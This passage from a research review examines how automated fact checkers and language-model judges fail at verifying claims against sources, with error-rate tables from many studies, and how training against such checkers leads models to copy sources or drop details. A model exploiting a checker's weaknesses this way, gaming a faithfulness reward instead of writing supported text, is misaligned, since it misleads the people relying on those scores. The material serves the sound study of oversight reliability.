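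The study also repeated the harmless edits from the work on short documents. Paraphrasing lowered AlignScore's average on the judgments from 0.52 to 0.38 and SummaC-Conv's from 0.33 to 0.21, but changed neither by more than 0.02 on the other two collections. When MiniCheck was given the whole document, its average barely changed on any of the three. Retrieval may explain part of this difference, because a paraphrased sentence can retrieve different snippets, while a checker with the full text doesn't depend on retrieval. Scoring the paraphrase against the snippets retrieved for the original sentence would help test this.

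For MiniCheck, the evidence supplied mattered far more than an extra round of paraphrasing. But the original summaries were already in their writers' own words, so paraphrasing them again may not have reduced their overlap with the source much.

Negation caused the biggest drops, lowering MiniCheck's score from 0.84 to 0.40 on the judgments. Many of those drops may be correct. An entailment model classified 54% to 68% of the sentences in the negated summaries as contradicting the originals, compared with about 5% or less for every other edit. Mujahid and colleagues suggest that a sentence can look contradictory by itself while the summary as a whole keeps its meaning. But their printed example doesn't support this, because the original says that certain fluid simulators learn from observations and the "equivalent" version says they do not.

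To see whether broad claims cause trouble, they measured how much each claim resembles the source as a whole:

breadth of claim = (1 / n) × Σ over all n source sentences of cosine similarity(claim, sentence)

Breadth should be low for a claim about one event and high for a claim that sums up the whole story. Overseers' scores fell as breadth rose for the judgments and, less steeply, for the stories. For the research papers, several overseers scored broader claims higher, perhaps because different papers repeat the same general points, so a single snippet is enough to support a broad claim.

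This pattern is consistent with scattered evidence causing false rejections, but not with a cruder form of overlap dependence in which any general resemblance to the source raises the score. Without labels, though, we can't rule out that the broad claims are wrong more often, since summing up a long judgment in one sentence is hard for people too.

### What people who have read the book say

Book-length studies can supply the missing labels, but collecting them is expensive. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) spent $5,200 hiring people who had already read one of 26 recent novels to judge 3,158 claims from model-written summaries. They chose books from 2023 and 2024 so that the models were unlikely to know them from training.

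Of the unsupported claims analysed, 50.2% took indirect reasoning to refute, and another 36.8% contradicted something the book says directly. The readers also found some supported claims hard to document. One knew at once whether a book "grapples with the scars of colonialism" but struggled to find a quotation that proved it. Another said that the right citation for a claim about writing style would be the whole book.

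Kim and colleagues then had two language models judge 723 of the claims. Readers had accepted 654 of these and rejected 69. In one setup, the models received evidence found with BM25, a standard search method that ranks passages by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. The error rates below are calculated from the published F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) and the number of claims in each group.

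| Judge | Evidence | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | None | 82% | 20% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Quotations chosen by the readers | 48% | 17% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Five passages found by BM25 | 33% | 41% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Whole book | 7% | 59% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Whole book | 5% | 41% |

When given the whole book instead of five passages, GPT-4-Turbo rejected far fewer supported claims but accepted more of the unsupported ones. Its overall agreement with readers improved mainly because most of the claims were supported. Accepting 59% of the unsupported claims is a poor result for an overseer meant to catch errors.

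Judges wrongly rejected more claims when given quotations chosen by people than when given passages that BM25 found by matching words. The quotations were often short and depended on their context, while the BM25 passages were longer. A judge needs both the right sentence and enough of the surrounding story to interpret it.

This comparison includes only 69 unsupported claims, so the false acceptance rates are rough. A larger study, *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024), found the same trade-off. Readers wrote its dataset, NoCha, which contains 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books. Each pair has one true and one false claim about the same event. A second group of readers checked a sample of the claims and agreed with the labels 97.4% of the time.

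One pair of claims on the NoCha website is about a fantasy novel in which a character named Nusis examines a "reagents key". The true claim is that she can't work out what type of portal the key opens, and the false claim is that she can. The key turns out to be a cure for a poison, which is why she can't find its portal. The two claims share nearly all their words, so overlap alone can't distinguish the true one from the false one.

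| Evidence given to GPT-4o | False rejections | False acceptances | Both claims in a pair right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 excerpts found by BM25 | 66.3% | 10.0% | 28.2% |
| 25 excerpts | 42.5% | 18.3% | 44.1% |
| 50 excerpts | 34.3% | 20.4% | 49.7% |
| Whole book | 22.5% | 24.1% | 55.8% |

Guessing would get 25% of pairs right. The first three rows use the same claims, but the last covers only the 617 pairs about books short enough for GPT-4o, so it isn't strictly comparable with them. As the model receives more of the book, false rejections fall by about half and false acceptances double. A developer who tested a retrieval-based checker only on supported claims would find too many rejections and retrieve more text, and might never notice the rise in false acceptances.

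Differences in wording may still explain some of the false rejections, because BM25 can miss a passage that expresses the claim in other words. The experiment doesn't separate those misses from cases where the evidence was spread over too many passages.

Karpinska and colleagues looked at the spread of evidence more directly by asking readers how much of the book one would need in order to judge 121 of the pairs. Six commercial models, given the whole book, did best when a sentence or two would do:

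| Evidence needed | Share of the 121 pairs | Models' average accuracy on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 12.4% | 59.8% |
| One continuous passage | 39.7% | 47.6% |
| The book as a whole | 47.9% | 41.6% |

The first row is based on only 15 pairs. Its accuracy is also surprisingly low, given that models of the time could almost always find a sentence planted in a long text. A planted sentence stands out because it is unrelated to the text around it, whereas a novel contains many sentences about the same people.

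An experiment with short stories supports that explanation. The models judged the same claims twice, once with only the relevant story and once with the entire collection it came from. Claude 3 Opus did as much as 44.5 percentage points worse with the full collection, even though the evidence and reasoning were the same. The Gemini models were fairly robust. Irrelevant text can therefore cause errors unrelated to how a claim is phrased.

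Models also differ a lot in which errors they make. On the same 937 pairs, Claude 3 Opus rejected 17.8% of the true claims and accepted 35.3% of the false ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a few months later, rejected 44.7% and accepted 16.5%.

Some of the models' explanations for their false rejections suggest that they required the book to state a claim explicitly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected a claim about a "benevolent" ghost because the novel never explicitly calls her that, although she comforts and protects the heroine throughout. This resembles overlap dependence, but the model identified the ghost as helpful, so the error was not simply a failure to match words. Such explanations may also be unreliable. In the cases that Karpinska and colleagues checked, 17% to 66% of the explanations for correct verdicts contained mistakes, depending on the model.

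These models are now old. Pham, Chang and Iyyer (2025) report in *CLIPPER* that by early 2025 OpenAI's o1-preview led on NoCha, with 67.4% of pairs correct. They also trained small models on thousands of artificial claims about books. This training raised an eight-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy from 27.9% to 76.0% on new claims of the same kind, but only from 16.5% to 32.2% on NoCha. The artificial claims came from chapter outlines, while readers' claims often depend on details that an outline leaves out.

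### How much of the difficulty is reasoning?

A checker can fail even when a single sentence contains all the evidence, because verifying the claim takes a further step. In an example from *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), the document gives the boiling point of water as 212F, the claim gives it as 100C, and the seven-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck rejects the claim.

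They blame surface matching because "100C" does not appear in the document, but the checker may equally have been unable to convert the units. Testing a claim about a different boiling point that also needed no conversion, or one with the same number in new words, would help distinguish these explanations. Their own checker, a one-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning, accepts the claim, but its reasoning incorrectly equates 100C with 100F.

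Standard tests contain few claims of this kind. Rao and Callison-Burch had GPT-4o-mini explain its verdicts on LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark behind the leaderboard discussed earlier, and then classified the explanations. Most explanations described finding a passage that states or contradicts the claim. Step-by-step verification was rare, reaching at most about 0.9% in any dataset. These figures probably understate the need for reasoning, because the analysis left out the 21% of cases where GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the label, which likely include many of the hard ones.

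The CNN/DailyMail part of the benchmark stood out because about half of its cases required combining information from several places. This gives another reason why most checkers do worse there than on XSum. Each sentence of a CNN/DailyMail summary may be easy to match on its own, but judging the whole summary requires combining many matches.

The small checker's mistakes differed by subject. On LLM-AggreFact, Rao and Callison-Burch found that it most often erred by accepting a claim because it resembled the source (5.3% of all examples), followed by failing to combine evidence (4.6%). On scientific claims, 41.4% of its errors were overly cautious: it rejected a claim because the document didn't spell out every part of it. On claims based on school mathematics problems, 43.2% of its errors were arithmetic, and both this checker and the larger MiniCheck did little better than guessing.

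The first of these categories is the least certain. People assigned the errors to types by reading the checker's output, and a false claim that resembles its source can get through for reasons other than the resemblance. Arithmetic mistakes are easier to recognise. When a document gives the figures for a day's sales and the checker can't work out that they total $18, rewording the claim to match the document wouldn't help, because the document never states the total.

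For stronger models, reasoning may no longer be the main obstacle. *Narrative World Model* (2026), which describes a memory system for writers of long fiction, tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 176 questions that each require several pieces of evidence from a story. The model, the questions and the scoring stayed the same, and only the text it received changed:

| Text given to the model | Approximate length | Correct answers |
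|---|---|---|
| The chapters that contain the evidence | 14,000 tokens | 100% |
| Passages retrieved by the memory system | 12,000 tokens | 89.8% |
| All chapters so far | 80,000 tokens | 85.2% |

The model made 18 errors with retrieved passages but none with the right chapters, so it could handle both the story's wording and the reasoning. The gap between the last two rows is small enough to be chance, but the model clearly did worse when given everything than when given only the right chapters.

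Answering a question differs somewhat from overseeing, because a question tells the model what to look for, while a false claim may point it towards the wrong part of the book. This test has no equivalent of the false claims in NoCha. Still, it suggests that stronger models may not share the small checkers' failures. A model that can't do the arithmetic will reject the claim about the bridge's age whichever sentences it receives, but a stronger one may need only the two dates to verify it.

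## Do language models used as judges have the same weakness?

A general language model can judge without being trained on entailment pairs, so it may never learn the shortcut found in MNLI. When Ramprasad and Wallace reworded summaries, GPT-4o-mini's scores changed less than those of most fine-tuned checkers, although the model relied partly on its own knowledge. Other researchers report that shared wording does sway LLM judges, but they measured overlap with different texts, only one of which is the source.

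| Text that the output overlaps with | In the case of Ostley Bridge | What a judge that relied on this overlap would do |
|---|---|---|
| The source | The passage about the closure | Accept the false sentence about the divers and reject the paraphrase |
| A human reference answer | A person's own summary of the passage | Score a summary by how closely it resembles the person's |
| The question | "Why did the bridge close in 1968?" | Accept an answer that repeats the question and gives no reason |

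### Similarity to a human summary

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied overlap with a human reference in *Blind to the Human Touch*. They gave a judge an article and two summaries of it, one by a person and one by a model, and asked which was better. Nine judges made more than 94,000 such choices. Eight of them had between 1 and 12 billion parameters, and the size of the ninth, GPT-4o mini, is not public.

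To control for length, Fang and colleagues used only articles whose human summary had 95 to 105 words, and prompted the models to write about 100. To control for order, they showed the judge each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its choice changed. They measured overlap by averaging four n-gram scores that compare the machine summary with the human one.

The judges rarely chose the human summary at any level of overlap. They chose the machine summary more often when it resembled the human one less. Only the smallest judge, the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3, didn't follow this pattern. Ties were more common at high overlap, and the Mistral judge chose the machine summary less than a quarter of the time once the overlap score passed 0.5.

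The overlap score compares the machine summary with the human one and ignores the article, so this is not dependence on overlap with the source. The score would be low whether the machine summary differed by copying more of the article or by copying less. The judges' task was also to choose the better summary, not to decide whether an article supports a claim.

Even as evidence about human references, the result has several explanations. Any judge should produce more ties at high overlap, because the two summaries are nearly identical. The machine summaries may also have been better, which can't be ruled out because no people judged the same pairs, or the judges may favour text by models like themselves. The summaries with the highest overlap were also produced differently. Ordinary machine summaries never scored above 0.55, so Fang and colleagues filled in the upper range by having models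 rephrase the human summary while keeping its long phrases.

### Words from the question

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, tested overlap with the question, in this case a search query. Four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) rated how relevant a passage was to the query, from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). When they could answer only yes or no, they rated 19% to 45% of passages too high and 2% to 11% too low, compared with human labels.

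To find out why, Yu and colleagues took passages that both people and the model had rated 0 and added one sentence at the beginning. For the query "do goldfish grow", the additions were:

| Added sentence | Answers the query? | Uses its words? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that "orange cyprinids" keep increasing in size | Yes | No | Mostly 1 or 2, rarely 3 |
| Presents "goldfish" and "grow" as an example of word grouping | No | Yes | Gemma's ratings rose about as much as for a real answer, while Qwen's mostly stayed at 0 |
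| Repeats the query | No | Yes | Gemma gave most passages a 3, while Mistral and Qwen were fairly robust |

Repeating a question doesn't help answer it, so the last row shows a clear error. Yu and colleagues also treat the modest ratings in the first row as a failure to recognise meaning without shared words. This is less convincing. A 1 or 2 may be fair because the rest of the passage is off topic, and "cyprinids" would puzzle many people too. An answer in the query's own words would have been a useful comparison, but they didn't include one.

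A passage about goldfish can be relevant to a claim about them without supporting it. Language models used as judges may confuse relevance with support. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which LLM judges confused criteria as different as fluency and relevance. Some developers guard against this in the prompt. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), the judge decides whether a quotation from a clinical guideline supports a claim. It also sees the question that the claim answers, with an instruction to use it as context and never as evidence.

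### The right topic on the wrong page

The most direct test of whether frontier judges rely on overlap with the source comes from law. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gave 14 model configurations a passage of legal writing with one citation marked, along with the text of the cited page or case, and asked whether the citation supports the claim. He created false citations by substituting an unrelated case or another case from the same document, or by changing only the page number. The page change gives the judge a page from the right case that should not support the claim.

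The table gives results for court opinions. The three middle columns are false acceptance rates.

| Judge | Unrelated case | Case cited nearby | Wrong page of the right case | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 8.4% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.4% | 9.8% | 51.5% | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 0.2% | 9.7% | 40.2% | 13.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | 18.8% | 63.5% | 4.1% |
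| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.3% | 11.5% | 43.7% | 11.0% |

The judges did better on legal briefs, where GPT-5.4 with reasoning accepted 18% of the wrong pages and Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 46%. Some of these acceptances may be correct, because a neighbouring page can support the same claim. Three legal analysts who labelled 23 citations from each collection agreed with the intended labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs.

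Verma concludes that the judges treat a shared topic as support, which is different from relying on shared words. In one of his examples, the claim quotes a court as saying that "statements must be analyzed in context", but the page GPT-5 received is about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation anyway and justified this with a sentence that isn't on the page. When GPT-5 accepted a wrong page for a claim that included a quotation, the quotation was absent from the page 92% of the time. A program that only searched the page for the quoted words would have caught those errors.

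Prior knowledge could also explain these results. The quotation usually comes from a different page of the cited case, and a model trained on court opinions may remember it. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) similarly reports that, even when given the full text of a decision, models often accepted claims that were good law in general but had no support in that decision. Repeating Verma's test with opinions published after the models' training would help separate memory from topic matching.

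Verma also tried a stricter prompt that told judges to look for quoted words and require support for the specific claim, and gave an example of a wrong page on the right topic. On court opinions, false acceptances of wrong pages fell by 10 to 28 percentage points, while false rejections rose by 1 to 25 points. He concludes that the prompt made the judges more sceptical but no more selective. His figures are more encouraging, because false acceptances fell by more than false rejections rose in 13 of the 14 configurations. Claude Opus 4.6's false acceptances fell from 63.5% to 48.5%, while its false rejections rose only from 4.1% to 5.1%.

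### Do judges reject valid paraphrases and inferences?

If judges fail as outputs drift from their sources, they should mainly reject supported claims. But LLM judges don't need exact wording to recognize a claim, at least for simple facts. In *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* (2026), an LLM judge checked whether artificial case notes expressed 17,722 facts they were meant to contain. It judged that the notes expressed 1,592 of these facts only in paraphrase, all of which a word-matching program had missed. No humans checked these verdicts, so some may be wrong.

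Claims that combine several facts are harder to judge. In *InteGround*, Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) gave judges claims that each need about three to five pieces of evidence, along with either all of that evidence or only some of it. The next table shows how often judges rejected claims with complete evidence (false rejections, FR) and accepted claims with incomplete evidence (false acceptances, FA). The last two columns are for an entailment model.

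| Collection | GPT-4o, FR | GPT-4o, FA | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, FR | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, FA | Entailment model, FR | Entailment model, FA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank (school science) | 2.6% | 65.6% | 14.7% | 32.1% | 12.9% | 20.6% |
| WiCE (Wikipedia claims) | 31.6% | 14.7% | 55.8% | 2.8% | 45.3% | 3.9% |
| HotpotQA (linked facts) | 17.8% | 25.2% | 33.0% | 5.0% | 17.8% | 9.8% |
| MuSiQue (linked facts) | 52.0% | 15.8% | 68.6% | 1.6% | 52.4% | 5.2% |

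Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected more than half of the supported claims in two collections, and it was also strict about novels in the NoCha study. GPT-4o was more lenient, especially about school science. Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues think judges fill gaps in the evidence from their own knowledge.

The labels exaggerate both problems, though. One MuSiQue claim labeled "supported" is that Honda, Toyota and Nissan opened American assembly plants in 1981. In the evidence, 1981 is the year of some export restraints, and the plants opened a decade after the 1973 oil crisis, so a judge would be right to reject the claim. In EntailmentBank, the missing fact may be as obvious as the northern hemisphere being a hemisphere of the earth. Few readers would reject a claim because the evidence left that out.

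*LogicGraph* (2026) has a cleaner example of gap-filling, from a formal logic problem. LLM judges accepted a proof step that left out the rule connecting its premises to its conclusion, apparently supplying the rule themselves. A formal verifier rejected the step.

Other studies have found judges that are too literal. *Peerify* (2026) examines programs that check the claims in peer reviews against the paper under review. In 83 of 150 errors on claims drawn from the papers themselves, the program found the right passage but didn't mark the claim as supported because the passage didn't repeat some detail word for word, such as an exact count. In another 54, the program failed to find the passage. The 83 rejections look like reliance on surface overlap, but a missing count can be a good reason to reject a claim if the judge is given only one passage. The figures also cover only errors, so they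 don't show what share of supported claims the program rejected.

In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), a judge gave no verdict on two claims that used "started living" to mean "was born", because it classed the phrase as ambiguous. In two other cases, two passages together supported a claim. The judge reached the right verdict but marked each passage as partial support, and an automatic consistency check then withheld the verdict because neither passage was enough on its own.

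### Citations in research reports

AI research agents search the web and write long reports with citations, often drawing on dozens of pages. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, used LLM judges to check such reports from 14 models. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A program splits the report into sentences and pairs each one with its citations. A citation at the end of a passage also counts for the uncited sentences before it.
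2. The program downloads each cited page and records whether the link works.
3. A judge decides whether the page is relevant to the sentence, using the page's first 5,000 characters.
4. A judge decides whether the page supports the facts in the sentence. It gives 1 if they are supported or consistent with the page, and 0 if they are contradicted, missing or uncertain.

For the commercial frontier models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but the pass rate for factual support ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5, with GPT-5.4 at 47.7%. These figures depend heavily on the judge in the last step. Onweller and colleagues calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, but they don't report how often they agreed with it.

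Two months later, several of the same researchers measured judges' error rates in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026). They had a report written on 25 topics and then introduced errors into about 60% of its claims. One altered claim called the Taylor series a finite sum, when the cited textbook says it is infinite. Six language models labelled the resulting 624 pairs of claims and citations, and a person reviewed their labels. Only 18.4% of the pairs, about 115, counted as supported.

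The eight judges that Leung and colleagues tested caught most of the deliberate errors, from about 86% of the subtlest to nearly all of the outright negations. But they also rejected many supported claims, from 18.3% for GPT-5.4-mini to 47.0% for GPT-OSS-120B. Leung and colleagues call false rejection the dominant error, though three of the eight judges passed more claims overall than they should have. Going by the published F1 scores, GPT-5.4-mini accepted about 14% of unsupported claims and GPT-OSS-120B about 2%.

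Such differences matter a great deal for results like those in *Cited but Not Verified*. If s is the share of claims that their pages really support, then:

pass rate = s × (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − s) × false acceptance rate

A pass rate of 47.7% would mean that about 50% of the claims were supported if the judge had GPT-5.4-mini's error rates, but about 90% if it had GPT-OSS-120B's. Error rates on deliberately altered claims may not carry over to ordinary reports, but the calculation shows that readers can infer little from a pass rate without knowing the judge's error rates.

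It is less clear whether rewording causes the false rejections. Leung and colleagues didn't measure how much wording the claims share with the cited pages. They also asked the judges whether the specific facts, numbers and dates were "present" in the page, without mentioning paraphrase or inference, which may encourage literal verdicts. A judge that followed this prompt closely might reject the claim about the bridge's age. The labels could also hide some false rejections, because if all six labelling models rejected a valid inference, the reviewer had to overrule a unanimous verdict to correct the label.

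In *Cited but Not Verified*, GPT-5.4's pass rate for factual support fell from 78.6% to 16.7% as the limit on its tool calls (searches and other actions) rose from 2 to 150. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. At least 92% of the pages remained relevant at every limit. Onweller and colleagues think models make more mistakes when they have too much information to combine, but drift could also help explain the declines.

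If the judge's error rates stayed the same, the fall must reflect a real loss of support, but the false rejection rate may have risen. A model that has read more pages can combine several of them in one sentence. The procedure checks that sentence against each cited page separately, so it can wrongly reject a claim whose support is spread across pages, just as checking a book piece by piece can. Reviewing a sample of rejected claims at each limit could test this.

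Some LLM judges are too lenient. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers and an LLM judge agreed 69% of the time on whether citations fully supported a claim, and the judge was more lenient in 85% of the disagreements. The same model can be too lenient on one task and too strict on another. GPT-5.2 found no hallucinations in 1,000 summaries from *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026), while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found them in 25.5%. In a sample of 100 disagreements, human annotators sided with Claude 84% of the time. But in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that an annotator considered supported, apparently because it applied a rule against overstatement more strictly. A judge's strictness therefore seems to depend on the task and the instructions as well as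 the model.

### Does reasoning before the verdict help?

A judge that writes out its reasoning could work through a paraphrase or an inference step by step. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared two open models with versions trained to reason this way, using claims from 14 datasets after removing those that nearly copied the document. Reasoning raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 78.1 to 81.7 out of 100, and Qwen2.5 32B's from 81.2 to 82.9. The reasoning model o1 scored 85.4, and the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck scored 81.2.

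These gains are modest and cover everything from light edits to claims that need several steps of inference. Seo and colleagues did find that o1, given a few solved examples in its prompt, was well ahead of MiniCheck on two datasets that require complex reasoning. Verma's results for GPT-5.4 are also encouraging, because reasoning reduced false acceptances of wrong pages without adding false rejections. But wrong pages only test whether a judge notices missing support, so these results don't show whether it recognises support in new words.

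Judges may also be right more often than human labels suggest. Seo and colleagues reviewed 344 cases where a model had disagreed with the label but given a sound explanation. They considered 117 of the labels wrong and another 159 cases ambiguous. In one ambiguous case, a judge accepted a claim on the grounds that "United" and "Red Devils" are both names for Manchester United. An annotator who didn't follow football could easily have missed the connection. The judge handled the change of wording well, but its verdict counted as an error because it disagreed with the label.

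### Evidence on the newest judges

Claude Opus 5.5 is the most recent model with published rates of both false acceptance and false rejection. In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), it checked whether numbers in papers by AI research agents could be traced to the evidence for them. It accepted 95% of the traceable claims, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 untraceable ones, and all 19 were numbers from the wrong source. A misattributed number may match something in the evidence exactly, so accepting it could be a form of surface matching. There are few ways to paraphrase a number, so the low false rejection rate may not hold for reworded claims.

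In *SciTrue* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 were the strongest single models at checking scientific claims, and a system combining them with others reached 96.2% accuracy on pairs of claims. The system also used cues from the claims' text alone, so its score doesn't measure only how well it compares claims with evidence.

There is no evidence on whether current frontier judges reject supported claims more often when models paraphrase, condense or draw inferences from the source. The studies by Fang and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues tested mostly small models on other kinds of overlap. The studies by Verma and by Leung and colleagues both tested frontier models from early 2026 against sources, but neither compared copied and reworded versions of the same claim. The results for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 don't include that comparison either.

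## Does training against a checker make models copy their sources?

The overseers discussed so far scored finished outputs. When developers use those scores as a training reward, the model becomes more likely to produce whatever scores well. Copying a sentence from the source is an easy way to write something the source supports, so training against a checker could push models towards the wording of their sources rather than make them drift from it.

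### An early case with human judges

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) reports this kind of copying with people as the judges. The team trained GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and news articles from CNN/DailyMail. People chose the best of four summaries, and a reward model learned to predict their choices from 60,000 examples. The team then used reinforcement learning to train GPT-2 to write summaries that the reward model scored highly.

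The trained model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% of the time on CNN/DailyMail. It was selective about what it copied, for example skipping greetings at the start of a post. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found that the source supported 26 on TL;DR and 29 on CNN/DailyMail.

Another version of GPT-2 was trained on human-written summaries before the same reinforcement learning. It copied whole sentences 6% and 30% of the time, but only 11 and 20 of its 30 summaries were accurate. When it paraphrased, it often swapped names or merged sentences in ways that changed their meaning.

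Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. The instructions told people to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copying is the easiest way to be accurate. Some people may also have judged accuracy quickly by looking for copied sentences, which would mean that these human overseers relied on surface overlap. That would help explain why they preferred the copying model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles.

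### Comparing models that copy equally

If copying makes summaries more accurate, a new training method can look better just because its model copies more. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, proposed comparing each system with a control model that copies about as much:

effective faithfulness = faithfulness of the system − faithfulness of a control with the same coverage

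To build the controls, they sorted training summaries into four groups by coverage (the share of a summary's words copied from the article) and trained a separate copy of BART on each group. People then judged the faithfulness of each control's summaries of 200 articles. On Gigaword, a dataset of news headlines, faithfulness rose from 72% for the control that copied least (50% coverage) to 89% for the one that copied most (87% coverage).

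The table compares four systems with these controls on Gigaword. The control figures are straight-line estimates between the two nearest controls.

| System | Coverage | Faithfulness | Control with the same coverage | Effective faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART trained on all the data | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| DAE training | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
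| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |

Loss Truncation drops the training examples that are hardest for the model to predict. DAE training skips the words that the DAE checker marks as unsupported. Both methods beat ordinary BART, but on the first dataset neither beat a control trained on summaries with more copying. On the second dataset, Wikihow, DAE training did slightly better than the control.

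Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement from such methods comes from extra copying, but their figures don't fully support this. Loss Truncation raised coverage by 3.4 percentage points, which should add only about 0.6 points of faithfulness at that part of the control curve, but faithfulness rose by 3.8 points. A safer conclusion is that the methods offer no clear advantage over training on more extractive summaries. With only 200 articles, differences of one or two points could be due to chance.

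Their own system, the selector, takes the four controls' outputs and picks the most reworded summary that passes a checker fine-tuned on the human judgements. When the human judgements themselves replaced the checker, faithfulness reached 98.0% with a coverage of only 63.6%. The controls' outputs therefore included many summaries that were both reworded and faithful, and a better checker could have found more of them.

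### Entailment as a reward

The next step was to use an entailment model directly as the reward. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023), a Google team did this for XSum. They expected that the reward alone might lead to copied or uninformative summaries, so they took two precautions. They started from a model that had already learned from human-written summaries, and they added a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the trained model's word choices move away from the original's:

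reward = (1 − α) × log(probability of entailment) + α × log(original model's probability of the summary / trained model's probability of it)

A higher α keeps the model closer to the original. The table shows results for the paper's largest model, which has 11 billion parameters. The two trained versions also differ in how randomly they sampled words.

| Measure | Before | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
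| Entailed, according to the reward model | 63.9% | 94.7% | 83.2% |
| Supported, according to people | 27.3% | 56.6% | 39.0% |
| Coverage | 68.9% | 75.0% | 72.1% |
| Density | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Length in words | 21.7 | 17.7 | 20.1 |

The summaries used more words from the source (higher coverage), but density stayed below 1, so the model was not copying long passages. Roit and colleagues suggest that coverage rose because the model dropped invented details, whose words tend not to occur in the source.

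The model also learned to include fewer details. The researchers examined 60 cases in which the reward model's label for a summary changed during training, usually from "not entailed" to "entailed". In 27 of them, the later summary left something out, such as the suspected crime in a report of two arrests. In 13, it made a detail less specific, such as by saying that astronauts had "returned to Earth" rather than "landed in Florida". The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, left out much more and wrote summaries half as long as the human-written ones.

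Shorter summaries aren't necessarily worse, since people rated the large model's summaries as more relevant and more concise after training. But *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) notes that many earlier attempts to train models for factual precision (the share of claims that are correct) also led to shorter and less detailed answers.

The gap between the reward model's verdicts and people's is more worrying. Before training, the reward model accepted 63.9% of summaries and people accepted 27.3%, so it accepted at least 36.6% of summaries that people would have rejected. That is about half of the 72.7% that people considered unsupported. After training with α = 0.1, people considered only 43.4% of summaries unsupported, but the reward model accepted at least 88% of those (38.1% of all summaries). Training removed many of the errors that the reward model could detect, and most of the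 errors that remained were ones it missed.

These rates are rough because people judged only 100 articles and were told to reject a summary for any slight deviation. Most remaining errors were added names, numbers, places and job titles. One summary correctly called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article never gave his job. Reliance on source overlap can't easily explain why the reward model accepted such additions, since the added words are not in the source. Roit and colleagues think the model may have relied on its own knowledge.

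### Why a faithfulness reward pays for copying

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of how a faithfulness reward can lead to copying. It studied models that answer questions from retrieved passages. The reward was the share of sentences in an answer that a seven-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck classified as supported.

They counted a sentence as copied if at least half of its words fall within runs of five or more words that also appear in the passages, and as self-written otherwise. In the Ostley Bridge example, the accurate copy counts as copied because 10 of its 14 words are in such a run. The false version, which swaps the divers and the engineers, counts as self-written because only 5 of its 14 words are.

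Take an answer with n sentences, of which n_c are copied and n_a are self-written. Let s_c and s_a be the shares of each kind that the checker finds supported, and let ρ = n_c / n be the share of copied sentences. The reward R is the number of supported sentences divided by n:

R = (n_c s_c + n_a s_a) / n

R = ρ s_c + (1 − ρ) s_a

R = s_a + ρ (s_c − s_a)

If copied sentences are supported more often than sentences the model writes itself, the last term is positive and the reward rises each time the model copies a sentence instead of writing one.

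People's labels show how large the difference can be. In RAGTruth, a collection in which people marked unsupported passages in models' outputs, 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of self-written ones contained errors. This gives s_c = 0.981 and s_a = 0.878. For an answer with 30% copied sentences:

R = 0.878 + 0.3 × 0.103 = 0.909

With 80% copied sentences:

R = 0.878 + 0.8 × 0.103 = 0.960

The share of unsupported sentences has fallen from 9.1% to 4.0%, but the model is no better at writing supported sentences of its own.

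A checker can increase copying even without training. Pham and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question and picked the one with the highest reward. For all four models and all four question sets, the chosen answers copied more than average. A developer who uses a checker only to choose among finished answers will therefore tend to show users more copied text.

### What the models learned

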